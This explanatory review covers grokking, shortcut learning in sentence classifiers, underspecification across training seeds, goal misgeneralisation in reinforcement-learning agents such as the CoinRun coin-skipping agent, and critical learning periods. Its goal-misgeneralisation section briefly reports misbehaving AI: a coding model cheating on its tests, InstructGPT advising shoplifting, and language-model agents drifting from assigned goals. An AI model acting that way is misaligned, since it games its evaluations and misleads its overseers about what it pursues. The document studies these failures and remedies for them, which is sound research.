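If the rule replaces memorised answers only because it is more efficient, a network should lose the rule when the amount of data drops far enough. Varma and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks on the full table until every answer was right, then continuing to train them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. Networks normally forget an old task while training on a new one, but here the researchers had only removed examples, and none of those left contradicted the rule.

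The theory also implies that the strength of the penalty should affect how fast a network switches from memorised answers to the rule, but not how much data it needs to switch. In the ungrokking runs, accuracy did collapse at almost the same training set size for every strength tested. One of Nanda and colleagues' results fits less well. Their networks never generalised on sums modulo 53 at the usual strength, but did when the penalty was five times stronger. With the weaker penalty, they may only have needed more time than the run allowed.

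Near the critical amount of data, the theory leaves open whether a network ends up using one mechanism or both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on the rest of the table. Others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The researchers suspect that many of the six would also have generalised fully with more time.

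A network's history also matters. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 sums, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the idea of a single critical dataset size an oversimplification. Early learning can evidently protect a correct rule too, since a network needs less data to keep the rule than to discover it.

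### A rival explanation of the delay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run did not use it. But Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without some method of discouraging overfitting. Randomly switching off hidden units during training worked as a substitute for weight decay, but a different penalty on the size of the weights did not. Varma and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may also tend towards efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does.

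Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain the delay differently in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network's features are the properties of the input that its hidden units respond to. Early in training, a network can sometimes fit its examples by adjusting how it combines its random initial features, while barely changing the features themselves. During this phase, which researchers call lazy training, the network behaves almost like a linear model. If the initial features suit the task badly, the fit does not extend to new inputs. The network generalises only later, when it changes the features themselves.

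Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. Its weights grew as it grokked, whereas those in Nanda and colleagues' network shrank. They could control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lengthened the delay because it lets the output change a lot while the weights hardly move, which keeps training lazy. Reducing the constant removed the delay, even in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This is good evidence that slow feature learning can cause grokking. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which may be why earlier studies linked them to grokking.

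*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) supports this picture with proofs for both stages of training. An earlier proposal, *Omnigrok* (2022), instead attributes grokking to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss vary with the weights. It also reports weaker grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules.

The two main explanations are partly about different things. Kumar and colleagues explain why useful features arrive late, while Varma and colleagues explain which solution a network ends up with. Late feature learning alone does not explain ungrokking, in which a network that already has good features loses the rule. The debate is still open. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unclear, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*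 (2026) treats the length of the delay as an unsolved problem.

### Delayed generalisation in language models

Grokking depends on training repeatedly on a limited set of examples. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network to add five-digit numbers. Training and test loss fell together when the network received new random sums at every step, but with only 700 fixed examples, the test loss dropped much later than the training loss. In modular addition, the delay also disappeared once the training set covered 60% of the table. A language model sees most of its pretraining text about once, so the conditions for grokking are largely missing.

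Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. At ten checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), they measured the loss on samples of the training text and the scores on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and question answering. Benchmark scores improved after the loss on related text had levelled off, at different times for different groups of text. The model passes each input through a selection of specialised parts, and the selections for different inputs became more alike during this period.

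The sharp jumps that Li and colleagues report are weaker evidence than they look. They grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to get them consistently right, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise at about that point. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint lightly before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that this fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect.

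Muckatira and colleagues used a design closer to the addition table. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether they gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one. They then separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not. For five of six suitable kinds of grammar, their main model reached 80% accuracy on pairs with seen phrases before pairs with unseen ones. The lag was larger than random splits of the same sizes would usually produce.

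That rules out group size as the cause, but phrases that occur in the training text are probably also more common and easier. Some may have appeared only after accuracy had risen, because the researchers counted phrases that appeared at any point in the 2,000-step run. The result supports only the conclusion that language models can handle familiar phrases before they apply the grammar more widely. It does not show that a model first memorised phrases and later discarded them.

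*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses "grokking" for something different in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write programs for puzzles based on a game about sorting robots. Before training, it solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were complete solutions. The rate then jumped to nearly 100%, and the trained model could also solve held-out puzzles of the same kind.

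The curve resembles grokking, but the reward during training was also close to zero before the jump, so the model had not learned even a wrong rule that fitted its training examples. Once it first found a strategy that worked, training quickly reinforced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns against using "grokking" for every late improvement in a test score.

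Varma and colleagues expect the idea of efficient and inefficient solutions to apply to larger models, but not the sudden jump. Modular addition has two separate kinds of solution with nothing in between. A language model relies on many mechanisms for spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic, which it learns at different speeds and which may each work only partly. Fine-tuning on a small, repeated set of examples resembles training on the addition table more than pretraining does, although it starts from features the model already has.

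Weight decay could correct the error in modular addition because the intended rule needed smaller weights than memorising the answers. If a shortcut fits all the training examples with smaller weights than the intended rule needs, weight decay should strengthen the shortcut instead.

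## Sentence classifiers with equal scores and different rules

Shortcuts are easiest to study in tasks where researchers can write them down in advance. One such task is natural language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given "The doctor visited the lawyer", a system should answer yes to "The doctor visited a lawyer" and no to "The lawyer visited the doctor". One shortcut is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The lawyer visited the doctor", which uses the same words but changes who visited whom.

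### A test built from diagnostic cases

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it in systems trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. Each pair's label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In every pair in the table, the second sentence does not follow from the first, but the shortcut predicts that it does.

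| Answer yes if the second sentence is ... | First sentence | Second sentence | Training pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the first | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

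Each row's counts include those of the rows below it. The word-overlap rule is right on 89% of the training pairs it applies to, and only about one training pair in 1,500 contradicts it. If the ordinary test has the same mixture, six or seven of its 9,815 pairs contradict the rule. A system that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Even the 261 contrary pairs are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can fit these by learning to answer "contradiction" when a negation disappears, while still using the overlap rule for everything else.

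McCoy and colleagues therefore built a separate test, HANS, from sentence templates. For each of the three shortcuts, they wrote five templates on which it gives the wrong answer and five on which it gives the right one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. The pairs on which a shortcut gives the right answer are neighbour cases, and without them a system that always answered no would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that no system could succeed just by rejecting sentences like "The book read the student".

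"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four systems, including BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on MNLI. All four did well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, they were almost always right on the neighbour cases but mostly scored below 10% on the diagnostic cases, where guessing would give 50%. On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and paid online participants averaged 76%. The online participants did about equally well whether the answer was yes or no, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain why the systems' errors fell mostly on one side.

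BERT got none of the swapped pairs right, although it had done well in earlier work at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. It probably had the information it needed, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for this task.

McCoy and colleagues retrained the systems on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs of the HANS kinds, and most then did very well on HANS. The exception was a system that ignores word order and so cannot solve some of the cases. The improvement was less general when the researchers left some kinds of pair out of the additions. BERT then scored 0% on pairs such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", where the answer is yes. The added examples included passive sentences where the answer was no, and BERT had probably learned to answer no to any passive. This replacement rule failed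 on similar pairs that the old shortcut had got right. Because the new examples were present from the start of fine-tuning, the experiment shows how to prevent a shortcut but does not measure how hard it is to remove one that a system has already learned.

### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times with different random seeds. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the examples.

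| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| All diagnostic cases for word overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Diagnostic cases for unbroken runs of words | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Diagnostic cases for grammatical units | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The runs scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other on the ordinary test, and any two agreed on 93% of the pairs on average. Their scores ranged from zero to two-thirds when subjects and objects were swapped. Someone who trained only one of these networks could have concluded that BERT ignores word order or that it often takes word order into account, depending on the network.

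Some errors appeared with every seed. All 100 runs failed on nearly every passive sentence, none did well on the cases testing the two narrower shortcuts, and even the best run got a third of the swapped pairs wrong. The runs therefore differed in how much they relied on word overlap, rather than dividing into some with the intended rule and others with a rival. Repeating the training exposes this variation, but finding the shared errors requires diagnostic cases.

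McCoy and colleagues suggest that the runs differ because the loss has many low points that training can reach equally easily. As remedies, they propose networks with stronger built-in biases or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence.

### Low-loss paths between runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined where the 100 runs had ended up. They took two trained networks, A and B, and blended their weights:

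blended weight = α × weight in A + (1 − α) × weight in B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from B to A. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates them. The barrier's height is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the average of the two networks' losses, weighted by the same α.

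Two networks can have a barrier between them even though they compute the same function, so a barrier alone does not prove that they follow different rules. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight, p, and then by another, q, when the correct output is the input itself. It fits perfectly when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1. Halfway between these solutions both weights are 0, so the output is always 0 and the squared error on an input of 1 rises to 1.

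Juneja and colleagues therefore compared the barriers with the HANS scores. Runs with high scores on the word-overlap cases were well connected to each other, and so were runs with low scores, but barriers usually separated the two groups. They also checked whether the barriers arose only because the same hidden units appeared in a different order, and found no reordering that would remove them. Grouping the runs using only their loss on ordinary MNLI pairs still predicted how they did on the diagnostic cases.

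*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting by basin and sorting by HANS score as essentially equivalent. In the original result, however, runs near the border between groups showed intermediate behaviour, and the groups also differed somewhat on the ordinary test. The two basins corresponded to different shortcuts. The larger group handled word order better but was more prone to the grammatical-unit shortcut, while the smaller group had the opposite weakness.

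Juneja and colleagues tested whether longer training would correct the runs by following networks learning to recognise duplicate questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. Some networks near the edge of the weaker group drifted towards the better one, while those near the weaker group's centre moved further in. An early rule can therefore become more firmly established as training goes on, and an early check might predict which rule a run will end with. But these networks kept training on the same examples, so the experiment did not test what matters for entrenchment, which is whether a batch of contrary examples would have moved them out of the weaker group.

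These basins may be less common in other tasks. Most earlier studies of image classification found that training from the same pretrained network leads to a single basin. Juneja and colleagues suggest that this is because image networks can rely on local textures, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on its overall structure. They found separate basins in three language tasks, although in one only a few runs fell outside the main group.

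### Grammar examples that favour two rules

The mix of training examples can determine whether the random seed matters. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The intended rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A rival rule moves the first "do", "does" or "doesn't" in the sentence, and gives the same answer here. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the rival rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

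The models never saw a question made from a sentence of the second kind, but some saw such sentences in another exercise, where they only had to copy a statement. Without these copied sentences, none of the 50 runs with different seeds learned the intended rule. When all the copied sentences were of the second kind, most runs learned it. Every run was perfect on the ordinary test in both cases. The copying examples changed how the models generalised when forming questions, even though nothing in the training set contradicted the rival rule for questions.

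With a mixture of copied sentences, the seed mattered much more. Some runs settled on the intended rule and scored 100% on the diagnostic cases, while others settled on the rival rule and scored 0%. Many did not settle, and their diagnostic scores kept rising and falling while their ordinary test scores stayed constant. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in diagnostic accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A run that alternated between 40% and 60% at successive checkpoints would have a value of 0.2, and a settled run would be near zero. An unstable run can appear to have corrected the wrong rule at one checkpoint but not at another.

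The number of different structures among the copied sentences also affected the results. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models applied the intended rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the intended rule.

In a second task, the models changed past-tense verbs to the present, and more sentences with a clause between subject and verb again pushed them towards the intended rule. But both tasks used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to larger models. The fine-tuned BERT networks could become more firmly fixed in one group, which suggests that instability is not universal.

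### Eye photographs, skin conditions and pretraining seeds

D'Amour and colleagues call training "underspecified" when runs with equal held-out scores can differ in this way. In one of their medical examples, they fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, changing only the random starting weights for the fine-tuning. The networks' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test. The new-camera set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but a statistical test suggested that size alone did not account for the difference. Two of the networks were about equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the actual rates of disease to a similar degree, but their calibration differed on the new camera.

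The evidence from skin conditions is weaker. The accuracy of ten networks varied more on individual skin types than it did overall. Chance could easily explain the variation for one common type. For another, the variation was larger than random groupings of the same size would usually produce, but D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

They also repeated the HANS experiment with a larger version of BERT, which has 340 million weights. This time they varied the pretraining too, producing five pretrained models and fine-tuning each 20 times. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, but they again differed widely on HANS. Some of the variation came from the pretraining seed, so how much a network relied on shortcuts was partly set before fine-tuning. Ordinary test scores were almost useless for predicting which networks would do better on HANS.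 The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

### Do larger models and broader data remove shortcuts?

One objection is that these networks were small or trained on narrow data, and that larger models trained on more varied examples will learn the intended rule. The HANS additions support part of this, since the right examples removed much of the overlap shortcut. Partial support also comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who compared 50 runs of a standard image network with 30 runs of a larger one that was first trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

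| Test images | Standard network | Larger network, more data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger network did far better on every difficult test, so the objection holds for average performance. It holds less well for consistency, because the spread between runs fell for pixelated images but rose for the other three difficult tests, and in all four it remained several times larger than on ordinary images.

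*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on one small task. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger, probably because fine-tuning the larger model was less stable. These figures come from the ordinary test, so they do not measure reliance on shortcuts, but they do show that a larger model can be less consistent from run to run.

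Recent work on vision suggests that many networks share some wrong rules. The press report *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes a study published in the journal *iScience* on 17 September 2026. A team led by Biyu He of New York University separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects in pictures. When only overall shape was available, more than 200 networks all did worse than people. Voss presents this as a structural problem that more data and larger models will not solve. That claim goes further than the result, because a failure shared by existing networks cannot rule out success with different training. The same report gives training data as a likely cause and new kinds of data as a possible remedy.

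The shape result has precedents. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concluded in 2018 that image networks use local edges and texture but not the overall arrangement of an object's parts. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, researchers gave one object the texture of another. Without shading or other depth cues, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials on average, compared with 87% for people. The comparison is imperfect because only the people were told to go by shape. But even when either shape or texture counted as correct, the networks reached only about 61%.

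A system trained on a large and varied set of examples may also do poorly in a new place. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite a network trained on over 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 studies in the United States. It was about 97% accurate on photographs from its training sources, but as little as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region. Their *PLOS Biology* article, *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, is an argument based on earlier studies, and the wildlife figures come from 2020. We also can't tell from the drop which rule the network had learned, or whether a network trained with another seed would have done better.

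These experiments leave the objection largely untested for language models. The larger BERT has less than a twentieth of the weights of the smaller Apertus model, and its failures on HANS are weak evidence about a current model trained on far more text. Passing HANS would not settle the matter either, because the sentence pairs have been public since 2019 and a newer model's pretraining data may include them or close copies. A convincing test would need new diagnostic cases and several independently trained models, but pretraining a large model repeatedly is very expensive.

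O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend testing a system on data from where people will use it. This would have revealed the wildlife network's poor performance, and perhaps the differences between the eye networks on a new camera. Such a test is less good at detecting the overlap rule if the new sentence pairs resemble MNLI, because so few of them would be diagnostic cases. To test for a rare failure, someone has to suspect the rival rule and write cases where that rule gives the wrong answer.

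## A game agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin

A system trained by reinforcement learning can also do well on every ordinary test while following a rule other than the intended one. Because such a system takes actions instead of labelling inputs, a wrong rule can amount to a wrong goal. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

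Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a game from the screen image for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and collected it only by accident.

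### How often the agent missed the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved or jumped to the right, at random, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, which could account for the difference. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

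Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. The larger this share, the less often the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes 2% as enough to prevent the failure in this game.

"Go right" and "reach the end wall" are different rules too, and the network had learned both. One output chooses the moves, and another estimates future reward. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. Koch and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

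### A wrong goal, a lack of skill or a wrong reward

The CoinRun failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues define it by three conditions in a new setting: the system is capable of the intended task, its behaviour does not fit the intended goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. A "goal" here is only a description that fits the behaviour, so a system can have one without desiring it or storing a representation of it. The test results can therefore show only which goals fit the behaviour in the situations tried.

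An agent that lacks skill fails differently from one that pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues give the example of changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's images so that it can no longer play properly. More skill would fix that problem but could make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what earns reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

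A third problem is a wrongly written reward, which gives unwanted behaviour a high score, as when a coding model cheats on its tests. The CoinRun reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it once the coin had moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems at once.

It can be hard to tell which of the two has occurred. Shah and colleagues leave the question open for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suggest that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, so "always give an informative answer" fitted the examples as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the reward was wrong.

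The reward was found only at the right-hand end, so arguably it never specified the coin in the first place. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but this ambiguity is the problem they want to study. When choosing a remedy, it still matters whether the problem was in the reward or the training levels. Rewriting the CoinRun reward would have achieved nothing, whereas adding levels with the coin elsewhere did help.

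### The small cost of a wrong goal in training

Suppose diagnostic levels, on which the two goals call for different behaviour, make up a share e of training, and the most that the wrong goal can cost on any of them is R. Then

average loss from the wrong goal ≤ e × R

With e = 0.001 and a coin worth 1, an agent that plays perfectly but always runs right averages at least 0.999 per level, while an agent that fetches every coin averages 1. The loss is less than 0.001 because the agent that runs right picks up some coins by accident. If it missed the coin in 41% of diagnostic levels, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, it would lose about 0.0004 per level. An agent that dies in 2% of all levels could gain 50 times that much by learning to survive them.

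The diagnostic levels are also rare. If each training update used 256 levels, about 77% of updates would include no diagnostic level. And an agent that never turns back for a coin never earns the reward that would reinforce turning back.

Training still puts weak pressure on the agent to correct this error. Once the agent has corrected its other errors, the small loss on diagnostic levels is the main one left to reduce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents slightly more robust in one of their games.

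They also proved a general version of the argument. Training normally stops at a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average reward is within some small margin of the best possible. If the share of diagnostic levels is no larger than that margin, at least one policy within the margin pursues the rival goal. Suppose the share and the margin are both 0.001, and after training the agent meets only diagnostic levels on which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward by more than 0.5. A policy within 0.001 of the best in training can then lose more than 0.5 per level. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but whether training produces it depends on the learner's inductive bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar result for training that is ambiguous between two goals.

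### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the best reward that any policy could get on a level minus the reward that the current policy gets. For an agent that always runs right:

| Level | Best possible reward | Agent's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin on a ledge that the agent runs past | 1 | 0 | 1 |
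| Coin that no agent can reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is high only on levels where the agent could have done better. Choosing levels by low reward alone would also select impossible ones, from which the agent learns nothing. As long as the agent ignores the coin, choosing by high regret selects levels that distinguish fetching the coin from running right, and nobody has to identify the rival goal in advance.

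In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, picks the mixture of levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains to reduce that regret. If the adversary raises the share of diagnostic levels from 0.001 to 0.5, the maximum average regret per level that the wrong goal can cause in training also rises from 0.001 to 0.5.

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If the method trains a policy to within 0.001 of that, the policy's regret is at most 0.001 on any mixture of the same levels, however rare the diagnostic ones were originally. This guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level or if the adversary is imperfect.

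Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games, where diagnostic levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the basic mixture. In the first game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In the second game, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and having about 1% diagnostic levels was enough. The share needed to correct a wrong goal therefore varies a lot between games.

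One regret-based method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner game, every regret-based version learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were diagnostic, and some still succeeded with fewer.

The main weakness was the estimate of regret, because the best possible reward on a level is usually unknown. The researchers instead used the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. This worked badly in the third game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually had many chests and few keys, so a mouse could do well by collecting every key. In the diagnostic levels chests were scarce, and the agent rarely got a high score by chance, so the estimated regret was too low and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers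 calculated the best possible reward exactly, which can't be done for most real tasks, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every share above zero.

The original mixture contained no diagnostic levels, so the adversary had none to replay. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels. In CoinRun, this would require a level generator that can move the coin. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct on unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

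Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy that needs no reward from the new levels. Their method compares images from training with unlabelled images from 50 new levels and constructs two candidate rewards, roughly "coin" and "right-hand end", and a person chooses between them. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of the randomly placed coins. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it on only one game, so the result is limited evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

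### Following the wrong leader and asking redundant questions

Researchers built CoinRun's test levels to expose the failure, but Shah and colleagues also found it in an existing agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and in training it often had a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers gave it a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent's inputs included its penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop.

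Shah and colleagues produced a similar error in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns, then evaluated a sum such as j + o − 6. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both the rule "ask for what you don't know" and the rule "always ask something first". Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their cases to show the failure, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common it is.

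More recent tests on language-model agents mostly examine a related problem, goal drift, in which an agent departs from a goal given in its prompt. *Technical Report* (2025) describes agents managing investments with competing goals, such as maximising profit and minimising emissions. When the researchers tested goal switching on its own, agents that had drifted almost always described their goal as a mixture of the two. Only GPT-4o mini named the competing goal alone. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to newer models and reports that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goal.

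Neither study reproduces the CoinRun design, in which an agent is trained on tasks where two goals coincide and then tested where they differ. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward answers that only look correct. One proposed safeguard is to score each step of a model's reasoning. The survey notes that the evidence for step scoring comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

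### Whether an early goal lasts

Like the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues added to MNLI, the diagnostic levels in the CoinRun and maze experiments were part of training from the start, so the results do not show how hard it is to remove a wrong goal once an agent has learned it. Another of Shah and colleagues' games comes closer to testing this. An agent that kept learning throughout earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As it became good at chopping, it usually cleared all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some. When the researchers let regrowth fall to zero, the trees died out before the agent learned to leave some, and it could not recover.

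Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them to reach a second. Afterwards they gave the agents a choice between two objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted, even for colours and shapes that the second goal did not have. Early preferences could also block new ones. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross and then a black cross had a much weaker preference for black than it would have had if the two goals had been different shapes.

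Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but the reverse was true in an earlier maze experiment by Koch and colleagues. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow gem, almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. An agent's bias towards one possible goal over another can evidently differ even between similar tasks.

In the runs Brown and Young base these conclusions on, each training maze held only the current goal object, so an agent in the second stage never lost reward by preferring the first object. The persistence of that preference is therefore not entrenchment in the strict sense, but the blocking of new preferences does show early training hindering later learning.

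## Blurred images and the lasting effect of early data

Early training can make a network worse at learning later, even when every label it saw was correct. The idea comes from research on eyesight. A cataract blurs what a child sees, and if surgeons remove it too late, the eye may never see sharply. Biologists use the term "critical period" for the stage of development in which such harm becomes lasting. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar stage in neural networks.

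### Blur, noise and swapped labels

Achille and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects in photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the networks for another 160 epochs on sharp photographs, so every network got the same amount of sharp training however long its blurred stage had been. Networks whose blurred stage lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs ended up making many more errors than one trained only on sharp photographs, up to three times as many.

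The researchers also blurred the photographs for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The harm was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast. Blur that began much later had little or no effect. They tried other kinds of faulty early data as well.

| Early training data | After the switch to normal data |
|---|---|
| Blurred photographs, correct labels | Lasting harm |
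| Upside-down photographs, correct labels | Quick recovery |
| Sharp photographs, labels swapped between classes | Quick recovery |
| Random noise instead of photographs | Lasting harm, but less than from blur |

Only the swapped labels taught the network a plainly wrong rule, such as answering "dog" for every cat, and it quickly unlearned that rule. The blurred photographs had correct labels but did lasting harm. Keeping a wrong rule and losing the ability to learn are therefore separate problems.

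The difference is probably due to which layers have to change. A network can correct swapped labels in its last layer, because the features that distinguish cats from dogs are still useful. Blur affects the features themselves. Achille and colleagues measured how much a network's output changed when they slightly altered the weights in each layer. A network trained on sharp photographs relied mostly on its middle layers. A network trained on blurred photographs for 100 epochs relied more on its last layers, and its middle layers remained underdeveloped even after the photographs became sharp.

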